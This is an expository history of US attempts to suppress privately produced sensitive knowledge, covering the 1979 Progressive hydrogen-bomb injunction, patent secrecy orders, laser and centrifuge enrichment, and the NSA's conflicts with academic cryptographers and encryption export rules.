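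Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who telephoned the magazine and urged it not to publish. When the editors refused, he gave the draft to the Energy Department. Day also sent the article to the department, on 27 February 1979, and asked it to check the technical accuracy, according to Judge Robert Warren's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine declined. The government sued on 8 March, and the next day Warren temporarily barred publication.

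### Whether public facts can add up to a secret

The lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that, under its theory, the government needed to show only that the article met the definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act required. It did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

The government admitted that some of the facts in the article were already public, but argued that it could still censor them if the assembled result threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Combining public facts can add information. If a design depends on ten facts, and public sources give two conflicting versions of each, a reader faces 1,024 possible combinations, and a writer who picks the right one has supplied something that none of the sources contained. Warren accepted this reasoning, finding that Morland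 had needed skill to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and to ask the right questions or guess well. He cited the precedent of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

The argument has no obvious limit, since every good review article selects and combines facts in this way. A writer outside the government also cannot know which combinations to avoid, because the list of secrets is classified.

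The government also argued, more conventionally, that the article contained a core of information nobody had ever published. Its best witness was the physicist Hans Bethe. Officials had cut his own article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Bethe swore that sizeable parts of Morland's text described the essential design and operation of the weapon, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's programmes knew these concepts.

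The magazine replied that any diligent person could find everything in the article, and that other nations already had or could get the information. It accepted that press freedom had limits, but argued that the First Amendment could not permit peacetime censorship based on conjecture about what a foreign government might do. Knoll added that publication would benefit the United States by showing that the country's safety did not depend on a secrecy system that failed to keep secrets.

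### Judge Warren's ruling

Warren ruled for the government on 26 March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by providing "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists. As an example of a blind alley, he cited French physicists who left the multiplication of neutrons out of an equation in the late 1930s, an error he said no one noticed for about a year. He answered the objection that other countries would get the bomb eventually by saying that delay can matter, and pointed to the German flying bombs and rockets that came too late to change the Second World War.

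American courts presume that prior restraint is unconstitutional, but in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court allowed for an exception in wartime, such as an order against publishing troop movements. Warren held that hydrogen bomb information was comparable. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Those papers were historical, the government had not convincingly shown that printing them was dangerous, and no specific statute covered them.

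His decisive argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct a wrongful ban on publication, but wrongly letting the magazine publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

Warren compared the sizes of the two losses but said very little about their probabilities. He found that the article "could" speed up the work of a country that would still have to build an industry, test a weapon and decide to use it. If a remote chance of nuclear war is enough to justify restraint, a judge could suppress almost anything about nuclear weapons. Warren was more convincing about how little the public would lose. He could see no reason why it needed construction details to debate nuclear policy, and the Argonne physicists had said much the same about the draft.

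Warren declined to appoint a panel of experts to advise him because he thought it would only add more opinions. At the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of the country's Nobel laureates, he offered the parties mediation. The mediators would have been two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a respected lawyer or retired judge, with ten days to negotiate the deletions. The offer failed and the injunction took effect. As far as Warren knew, it was the first of its kind in American history.

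### What the suit revealed

Some of the scientists who opposed publication had little sympathy for the government's legal theory. George Stanford, one of the four Argonne physicists, telephoned Day before the suit to warn that the article might take some of the mystique out of the hydrogen bomb and so prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Rathjens made a similar argument. Their argument seems stronger than the claim that the article was a recipe, because it applies even if a capable country could work everything out for itself. Day replied that mystique did not deter governments with the means and the desire to build the bomb, and that it mainly kept the American public ignorant. The Federation thought publication could damage both non-proliferation and the First Amendment. It also expected the problem to recur with other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

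The defence also had weapons experts. According to Morland in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*, its star witness was Ray Kidder, who had designed nuclear weapons at Livermore.

The most damaging criticism of the suit came from DeVolpi and colleagues, who argued that it revealed more than the article did. Before March 1979 no outsider could tell whether Morland was right. Then government officials stated in public affidavits that his description was essentially correct though incomplete. Warren also wrote in his published findings that public sources suggested several possible designs, that none of them correctly described the American type, and that Morland's account was more accurate than any of them. A foreign weapons programme that had been weighing several designs could now drop all but Morland's.

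The four physicists described this apparent breach of security in a letter to Senator John Glenn. The Energy Department then classified the letter, but the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed it anyway. The physicists later concluded that without official confirmation the article would have had essentially no value to another country. This is slightly overstated, since even an unconfirmed list of plausible ideas can save a team some searching. But confirmation was probably worth more than the ideas, and only the government could provide it. The government could have avoided much of the damage by keeping its affidavits under seal.

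### Why the government dropped the case

Over the summer, new evidence discredited the claim that the information was secret. The government had declassified a revealing 1956 weapons report by mistake, and the *Encyclopedia Americana* had printed an important diagram, associated with the physicist Edward Teller, that officials had never cleared. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. By the time the appeals court heard the case in September, the government was making a new argument, that the First Amendment does not protect technical information.

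The press had also changed sides. In early March the *New York Times* called a week or two of restraint "a tolerable price". By 25 March it was calling the suit a case against free inquiry.

A letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, ended the dispute. As a hobby, Hansen had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the Energy Department classified. Hansen worked out his own design without having seen Morland's and described it in the letter, which he sent to Senator Charles Percy. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted prominent figures who, he claimed, had revealed secrets. The department classified the letter and obtained a court order barring the *Daily Californian* from publishing it, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it on 16 September. The *Chicago Tribune*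 had told the government that it also intended to print parts of the letter.

The government then dropped the case, saying that the Hansen letter had revealed the secret. DeVolpi and colleagues, who were not neutral, thought it was relieved to escape a case it was losing before a court could reject its reading of the Atomic Energy Act. Both explanations are plausible, since an injunction against the magazine protected very little once the letter was in print. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* dates the article's publication to November 1979. The restraint had lasted about six months. A criminal investigation into leaks ended a year later without charges.

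### Whether publication spread the hydrogen bomb

Warren found that publication could materially reduce the time some countries would need to get a hydrogen bomb. One rough check is to compare how long countries took to get from their first atomic test to their first hydrogen bomb test before and after the article appeared.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between |
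|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |
| India | 1974 | 1998 (claimed) | 24 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 2016 (claimed) | 10 |

The five countries that developed their bombs without Morland's article took three to eight years, while the two that could have read it took ten and twenty-four. Many outside experts doubt the claims in the table for those two countries, though a much larger North Korean test in 2017 was more convincing. No public evidence connects either programme to Morland.

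Seven countries are a small sample, and they differ in wealth, motives and outside help. India conducted no nuclear tests between 1974 and 1998. The comparison therefore cannot rule out that the article saved some programme a few months, and weapons laboratories do not disclose which publications they use. The comparison is still evidence against a large effect. No one could now separate the article's influence from that of the affidavits, the Hansen letter and the 1956 report, which all became widely known in the same year.

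### What the case left undecided

The appeals court's published decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists of one word, "dismissed". The court did not decide whether Congress can make secret what a private person works out from public sources, whether a combination of public facts can be Restricted Data, or whether the First Amendment protects technical information less than other speech. Warren had answered the first two questions in the government's favour, but only in a preliminary trial-court order, which binds no other judge.

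Warren's reading of the Act's phrase "reason to believe" is also untested. Zhang and Henderson observe that he treated the required belief as more or less given once the government had shown that the information could do harm. Knoll had sworn that he was totally convinced publication would help the country, but on Warren's reading a sincere belief of that kind is no defence.

The born secret rule therefore survived without review by a higher court. The columnist Anthony Lewis wrote in the *New York Times* that the six months of restraint remained "a dangerous precedent ready for use by other Administrations". The government can still ask a court to stop a private author from publishing, and whether the Constitution allows this is no clearer than it was for Morland.

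## Secrecy orders on private inventors

The government had to sue to stop Howard Morland from publishing his article. Stopping an inventor who wants a patent is easier, because the application goes to a government office first. The application also has to explain the invention well enough for others to make it, so an application for a dangerous invention contains instructions for building it. A Navy patent lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's hull paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application was "a book which tells the complete story". His testimony appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

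In 1917, Congress first let the Patent Office keep inventions secret, but only in wartime. It dropped the wartime condition in 1940, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 replaced the temporary laws with a permanent one.

### How an order works

Patent examiners with security clearances screen every application against the defence agencies' lists of sensitive technologies and refer possible matches to those agencies. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. When the government has a property interest in the invention, usually because it paid for the work, the agency need only find that disclosure "might" be detrimental.

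Very few patent applications result in a secrecy order. In fiscal 1979 the office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 and issued 243 orders. Of the 243 applications placed under orders, 200 already carried classification markings when they arrived, so the orders added little to their secrecy. The other 43 carried no markings.

*Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the US patent office (USPTO), describes three types of secrecy order, which vary in strictness. The mildest allows the technical data to be used widely and patent applications to be filed in certain foreign countries, but prevents unlawful exports. Another treats the data like any other classified material, and a general order covers everything else. Anyone who knowingly breaks an order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and may lose the patent application and any claim to compensation.

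Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. During a national emergency, the agency doesn't have to renew it. The emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 kept orders in force without review until March 1979. When the agencies then had to review them, they renewed 3,300.

An inventor can ask the patent office to lift an order, but the office forwards the request to the defence agency, which decides. If the agency refuses, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order had ended before the Secretary ruled. The USPTO now expects about five requests a year to lift an order, although more than 6,000 orders are in force.

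### The number of orders

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* publishes the patent office's figures through fiscal 2024. "John Doe" orders are secrecy orders on private inventors whose work had no government support.

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
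| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 new "John Doe" orders for fiscal 2025. The web page *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), evidently updated since, lists 102 new orders and 30 rescinded that year. The net increase of 72 exactly matches the rise from 6,471 to 6,543.

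Over the six years, about one in eight new orders went to a private inventor. The risk to any one applicant is very small. Applicants file about 600,000 applications each year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so even in 2024 fewer than one in 1,600 led to an order.

### What an order costs the inventor

David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, spent years looking for a buyer for a new explosive. By 1955 he had interested the United Mine Workers in financing production, and he applied for a patent. The government imposed a secrecy order in March 1956. It lasted only a year, but Moore testified that it "totally ended" the union's interest. Meanwhile, the Navy had tested a free sample with good results and sent the report to 43 government laboratories and contractors, but not to Moore. This is mostly Moore's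 account, and nobody knows whether the explosive would have sold.

The Act gives inventors a right to compensation, both for damage from the order and for any government use of the invention. The agency that asked for the order decides how much compensation is fair. If the inventor does not accept that amount as full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of it, and the inventor may sue for more. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes why a loss is hard to prove. The best evidence would be customers, licences or investors, but the order stops the inventor from approaching any of them. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), a court accepted that lost financing and licences could count as damage, but after a trial the inventor recovered nothing because the evidence was speculative.

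The House Committee on Government Operations found that inventors had filed 29 claims for compensation with the Defense Department since 1945, while the armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders. Eight claims had been settled and ten denied. International Telephone and Telegraph received one of the largest settlements, $1 million in 1961, mostly for the government's use of a radar invention. The committee concluded that claimants with enough money and persistence could eventually collect compensation.

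### Criticisms and the government's reply

The committee complained more broadly that an order rests on an official's opinion, which nobody outside the agency checks. Agency heads had delegated the decision far down the ranks, and no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. The Federation of American Scientists noted in its figures for 2018 that the criteria are still secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how widely the agencies apply them. "John Doe" orders are also a prior restraint on private speech, but the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no inventor who had challenged one on First Amendment grounds.

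Weak review of secrecy orders can keep an invention off the civilian market for no reason. The Conductron Corporation made radar-absorbing tiles for military aircraft and told the Air Force in June 1970 that the tiles would be ideal for some commercial uses, such as antenna design. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, partly because the rest of the field had advanced, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

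Eric Fygi, a lawyer for the Energy Department, gave the government's fullest reply in a letter to the House inquiry. He wrote that his department used its power sparingly, and that officials could remember only one order in 14 years on a private invention that did not contain Restricted Data. He also thought the existing rights to compensation were enough to prevent unfair losses. The figures support his claim of restraint, which is a reasonable answer to the charge that the government suppresses inventions on a large scale. But his claim about compensation is hard to accept, given how few inventors had won any.

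The system's largest gap is that it screens only patent applications, so it misses inventors who publish in a journal instead or keep their inventions as trade secrets. In 1978, after an order on a cipher device, the director of the National Security Agency acknowledged that the question of an order would not have come up if the inventor had chosen academic publication. A person who means to misuse an invention has no reason to seek a patent, so the burden falls on people who want to do business openly.

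Nuclear law partly closes this gap. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who invents something useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy must apply for a patent or report the invention to the government within six months.

### KMS Fusion

The Atomic Energy Commission believed that privately invented nuclear technology was secret from birth, and in 1964 it began drafting a rule to that effect on "Private Restricted Data". A Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress had intended such a drastic power, and the New York City Bar Association called the legal basis "fragile" and the rule unconstitutional. The Commission shelved the draft in January 1969. Later that year, a small company in Michigan presented it with the problem the rule was meant to solve.

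Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, had calculated that lasers could set off fusion in small fuel pellets, perhaps cheaply enough to generate power. The government had paid for the early calculations. Brueckner was also a consultant to KMS Industries, whose founder, Keeve Siegel, wanted to build a business on the idea. In Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), Brueckner recalled that the Commission's director of classification advised him to apply for patents, and that its security officials told him in 1969 that his work was classified and had to stop.

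The idea overlapped with the design of hydrogen bombs, which Brueckner knew from consulting at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953. A Los Alamos physicist accused him of stealing it. The weapon designer Ray Kidder maintained that the Livermore laboratory had worked on laser fusion since about 1960. Brueckner said he had not known of any such work, though he later accepted that his knowledge of the bomb had in some way influenced his early designs. An inventor in this position can hardly prove that his idea was independent, because the government's earlier work is secret.

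After Siegel and Brueckner appealed to the commissioners, the Commission let KMS continue at its own expense under a contract that bound it to secrecy. This avoided the question of whether the law covered private research. KMS could hire scientists, build a laser and raise money from an oil company, but it could not freely publish. In 1972 Livermore scientists described the central idea in *Nature*, and Brueckner was upset to read things that classification had kept out of his own papers. According to Inverse, Brueckner's patent applications had led the government to declassify the Livermore work.

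Brueckner filed his main application on 13 July 1970. A secrecy order followed in October and lasted four years. The patent office then rejected the application because it considered the invention useful only in an atomic weapon. The Energy Department sided with Brueckner, and a court overruled the patent office in 1980. The patent was issued in October 1981, more than eleven years after the application. Brueckner earned nothing from his patents, which belonged to KMS.

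The government laboratories did better than KMS. They published first, and Brueckner thought the company's results had spurred the Commission's programme. KMS ended up working for the government, under contracts that GAO reviewed in *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978). Secrecy probably did not prevent a fusion power station from being built. Brueckner estimated that the Commission had delayed the company by only a few months, and his calculations had understated the laser energy needed by a factor of about a thousand.

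### SILEX

SILEX is a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve invented it in Sydney, and their company, Silex Systems, began developing it in 1992. In 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. Cheaper enrichment would help power stations, but it could also help a country make bomb material.

In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that parts of the method were now Restricted Data. The decision followed a 1998 rule under which only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify private information, in writing and with public notice. Unlike a secrecy order, it did not depend on a patent application. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called the decision "a highly unusual infringement on freedom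 of speech", but reported that the owners would not contest it.

The United States has classified private technologies other than SILEX, including KMS Fusion's and another laser enrichment method, although many accounts describe SILEX as the only one. The Federation of American Scientists made the same claim, then corrected it after officials remembered the other two. In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission also issued a notice telling anyone who demonstrated a way to separate isotopes to report it and await instructions.

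The owners had good reason to cooperate, because they could still develop, license and profit from the method as long as they worked with approved partners under security rules. General Electric later agreed to pay Silex Systems royalties of up to 12 per cent, according to Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation*. Classification also hid from competitors the details that a patent would have revealed. Silex Systems was based in Sydney, so American law alone could not have silenced it. The arrangement worked because the company wanted an American market and, as Newsfile's *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* records, the Australian government also classified the technology.

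### The gas centrifuge

SILEX shows that governments can control an invention when they know the inventors and give them a way to make money. The gas centrifuge, an older machine for enriching uranium, shows how that control can still fail.

By 1960 private companies in Western Europe had made the centrifuge attractive, and several American companies wanted to work on it. Officials worried that it would allow cheap enrichment in small plants that a country could easily hide. The United States persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research. At home, the Atomic Energy Commission put private researchers under its secrecy rules from April 1961, even if they wanted none of the commission's data. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, had already described the basic machine in an unclassified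 American report in 1960, so the agreement protected later improvements.

The companies kept those secrets, but Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist employed by a subcontractor, did not. In 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, the enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Khan saw secret centrifuge designs there, and when he left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, he took design information and the names of suppliers with him. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, until investigators exposed it in 2003 and 2004.

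Classification had been in place for about fifteen years when Khan left with the designs. It restricted who could invent and publish, but Khan did not need to do either. Stopping him would have taken better vetting, tighter limits on what each employee saw, and stricter export controls on the parts that Pakistan bought from European firms. Commercial success made this harder, because an enrichment industry needs many employees and suppliers, any of whom could leak the designs. A full-scale SILEX plant would face the same problem.

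Even with stolen designs, buyers did not get quick results. Iran obtained centrifuge drawings in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until 2006. Libya bought designs, parts and advice, and gave up its programme in 2003 without a working enrichment plant.

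## Academic cryptography and the NSA, 1977–2000

Anyone with a computer can use an encryption method, whereas a centrifuge design is of little use without factories and suppliers. In the 1970s this became a problem for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, because university researchers began to invent ciphers that the agency might not be able to break.

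Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In older systems the sender and receiver shared one secret key, which they had to exchange beforehand, for example by courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Each user has two mathematically related keys, one published and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed this in 1976, in a paper that also introduced digital signatures, as Bomgardner notes in *Non-Secret Encryption*. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced RSA, a practical public-key system.

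The Stanford paper also showed how two strangers can agree on a secret key over an open line. Suppose they publicly choose the prime number 29 and the base 2. One secretly picks 5, computes 2⁵ = 32, and sends the remainder after dividing by 29, which is 3. The other secretly picks 8 and sends 24, the remainder of 2⁸. The first then raises 24 to the fifth power, and the second raises 3 to the eighth. When they divide by 29, both get the remainder 7, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper who saw 29, 2, 3 and 24 would have to work back to 5 or 8. That is easy here, but with primes hundreds of digits long no computer of the time could do it.

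### The letter of 1977

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to warn the institute that publishing work like Hellman's might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on arms exports. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers, and his group was due to present more work at an IEEE symposium that October. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also describes the warning as unofficial.

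Hellman had tried to avoid a conflict by asking NSA staff which areas of research to stay out of, but they would not tell him, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. He promised the university would defend Hellman, but it could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, since a long court case would hurt them more than it would hurt a tenured professor. On 10 October the students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers. The government took no action.

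### Two secrecy orders

The NSA's next attempts had the force of law. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device with a grant from the National Science Foundation, and his university's patent foundation applied for a patent. In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the NSA's request. Davida learned of it by telephone, with several students in the room. His department had been sending a technical report on the work to anyone who asked, and he now had to give the government the recipients' names. He worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it himself.

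Newspapers reported the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in the open literature.

Inman personally approved the other order, which covered a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones that Carl Nicolai and two partners had invented in Seattle. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes the agency's internal history of the decision. The engineers and the staff who protected American communications both opposed an order. One senior official pointed out that the device used well-known techniques and that it was too late to "close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. But the operations staff thought the invention was dangerous,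 and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". The Army's reviewer had also advised against secrecy, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

The inventors went to the press, and the Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978. Inman later told Congress that the inventors' publicity people were using the order to sell the scrambler, arguing that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be worth buying.

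Neither order protected much, since one covered published work and the other known techniques. Inman then changed the procedure so that a board of the NSA's most senior employees had to agree before the agency requested an order. The House Committee on Government Operations recorded with approval that by 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

### Inman's call for restraint

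An internal panel had given Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers and companies to cooperate. He first wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, to make some cryptography secret no matter who produced it. But Congress and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over trade and research, and the NSA's history calls the proposed bill "dead on arrival".

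The NSA had avoided publicity for 25 years, but in January 1979 Inman made his case in a public speech. He argued that open research could harm the country because foreign governments might learn that their codes were weak and replace them, and academics might discover principles that the United States used in its own codes. Replacing those codes could take decades. Mitchel Wallerstein (1982) reported in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that some encoding machines then in use dated from shortly after the Second World War, and that the NSA was working on codes meant to last through 2030.

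Inman accepted that any restriction should cover only a central core of information. He also said the government should bear the burden of proof, a court should review each decision, and anyone who lost money should receive compensation. Inventors under secrecy orders had few of these protections.

Hellman had already given the main counterargument in a 1977 memo to Stanford's lawyer. He agreed that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but thought circumstances had changed. Businesses were now putting valuable data on computers and needed good encryption, he argued, and a lack of it would itself threaten national security. The two men were largely talking about different users of the same knowledge. A published cipher that protects a bank from thieves can also protect a foreign embassy from the NSA.

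The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In 1977 two of its officials suggested to the National Science Foundation that a presidential directive gave the NSA control of all cryptographic work. The House committee found no law, policy or regulation to support that claim. In August 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to pay for them. Adleman feared that the NSA might classify his results and refused its money. The foundation approved his grant in December, but required him to report any results that might need classification and to hold them for up to 60 days during a review.

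The NSA could not always tell which proposals mattered. It had reviewed and approved Rivest's application for a grant that helped pay for RSA. According to the agency's history, his wording was so general that the reviewers "did not spot the threat". Any attempt to control a principle through research funding faces this difficulty, since applicants often do not know what their work will produce.

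### The voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel and Davida. None of them sought a security clearance, so they had to accept the agency's claim that publication could do harm as a working assumption. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

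In 1981, *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*, printed in *Communications of the ACM*, recommended a voluntary trial of NSA review before publication (Denning, 1981). The NSA would consult the professional societies and announce which subjects it wanted to see. Authors in those areas would send it their manuscripts when they sent them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and, as far as secrecy allowed, explain any cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors would not have to submit papers or follow the agency's advice.

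Only Davida dissented. He thought basic research was too hard to separate from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would be a step towards compulsory review.

About 46 papers had gone through the system by 1982. The NSA objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. These numbers are a sign of goodwill, but they are weak evidence of how much harm the review prevented, because the most important papers had come out years earlier and researchers who distrusted the agency could opt out. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get out, because the journal's referees would already have a copy while the agency was reading it.

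By 1989, Merkle was at Xerox and had designed two fast ciphers, Khufu and Khafre. That year, Xerox showed his paper on them to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. Someone who had received a copy for review passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

Inman recalled that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. It had depended on the field being small enough for one expert agency to read every paper. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year.

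### Encryption as a munition

The export rules lasted longer. The State Department's Munitions List covered encryption devices, and later encryption software, alongside weapons. Exporters needed a licence, and the NSA did the technical evaluation. Like other export controls, the rules covered technical data but exempted published information. But a footnote made the publisher responsible for getting any approval needed before publication.

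In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that these rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. It thought a review requirement with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards might be lawful. Inman disagreed, and the department's opinion was not public until a House subcommittee released it in February 1980. That month the State Department said the footnote did not require review before publication and the rules did not cover basic theoretical research. They still covered algorithms with "advanced cryptologic application".

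For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion, few enough to try one by one. The Netscape web browser used 128-bit keys in its American version and 40-bit keys in its export version. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a computer scientist in France, broke a message from the export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

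The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department decided that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could leave the country without a licence, although it contained printed source code. A disk with the same code needed a licence. The distinction had some logic, because a reader had to type in the printed code and correct the errors, while a disk was ready to use. But the obstacle was small enough that in 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt the encryption program PGP by scanning thousands of printed pages.

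### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it and post its source code on the internet. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and it told him he did. He sued in 1995.

His lawyers argued that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain methods to each other, often more precisely than English allows, and that requiring a scientist to get a licence before publishing it is a prior restraint. The government answered that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas it expressed, since anyone could feed the code into a computer and have a working encryption machine.

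The case was hard because both descriptions are accurate. Source code is a set of instructions that a machine can carry out without any tacit knowledge. This makes it more dangerous than a description in a journal, but no less useful for communication between programmers.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in December that the State Department's arms licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Under Supreme Court precedent, a licensing system for speech must have short deadlines and prompt court review in which the censor has to justify the restriction. The arms rules lacked these safeguards, as the Justice Department had warned in 1978. In 1997 Patel ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's rules, which had replaced the State Department's for civilian encryption.

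A federal appeals court upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority limited its decision to source code. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer. In September the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before that hearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court. In 2003 a judge dismissed what remained of the case after the government said it would not enforce the rules against Bernstein's research.

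Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but would need a licence to export it electronically, because it contained code. Junger sued and lost in 1998, when the trial judge held that encryption code was essentially functional and that exporting it was not protected speech.

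The appeals court reversed that ruling in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said courts should also consider what the code can do. The government could still restrict code if the restriction served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdened no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

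The appeals decision in Junger's case is therefore the one that survived, and it binds federal courts only in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Patel's rulings can persuade other judges but do not bind them. The claim that the courts struck down the export rules in the 1990s is accurate only for Bernstein's trial court. Both suits, like the *Progressive* case, became less urgent when the government gave way, and no higher court finally decided whether requiring a licence to publish dangerous code is constitutional. Defenders of 3D-printed gun files later relied on the same argument about speech.

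### How the rules changed

The government relaxed the controls in three main steps.

- In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key.
- In 1998 the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. It also allowed stronger encryption for banks, insurers, health organisations and some online merchants abroad.
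- In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with any key length after a single technical review, except to a few countries under embargo. People who posted free source code on the internet had only to notify the government.

By the late 1990s the NSA itself supported looser export rules, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). American companies were also complaining about lost sales to foreign competitors, and the lawsuits were going badly for the government. It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most.

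### Two measured cases of rediscovery

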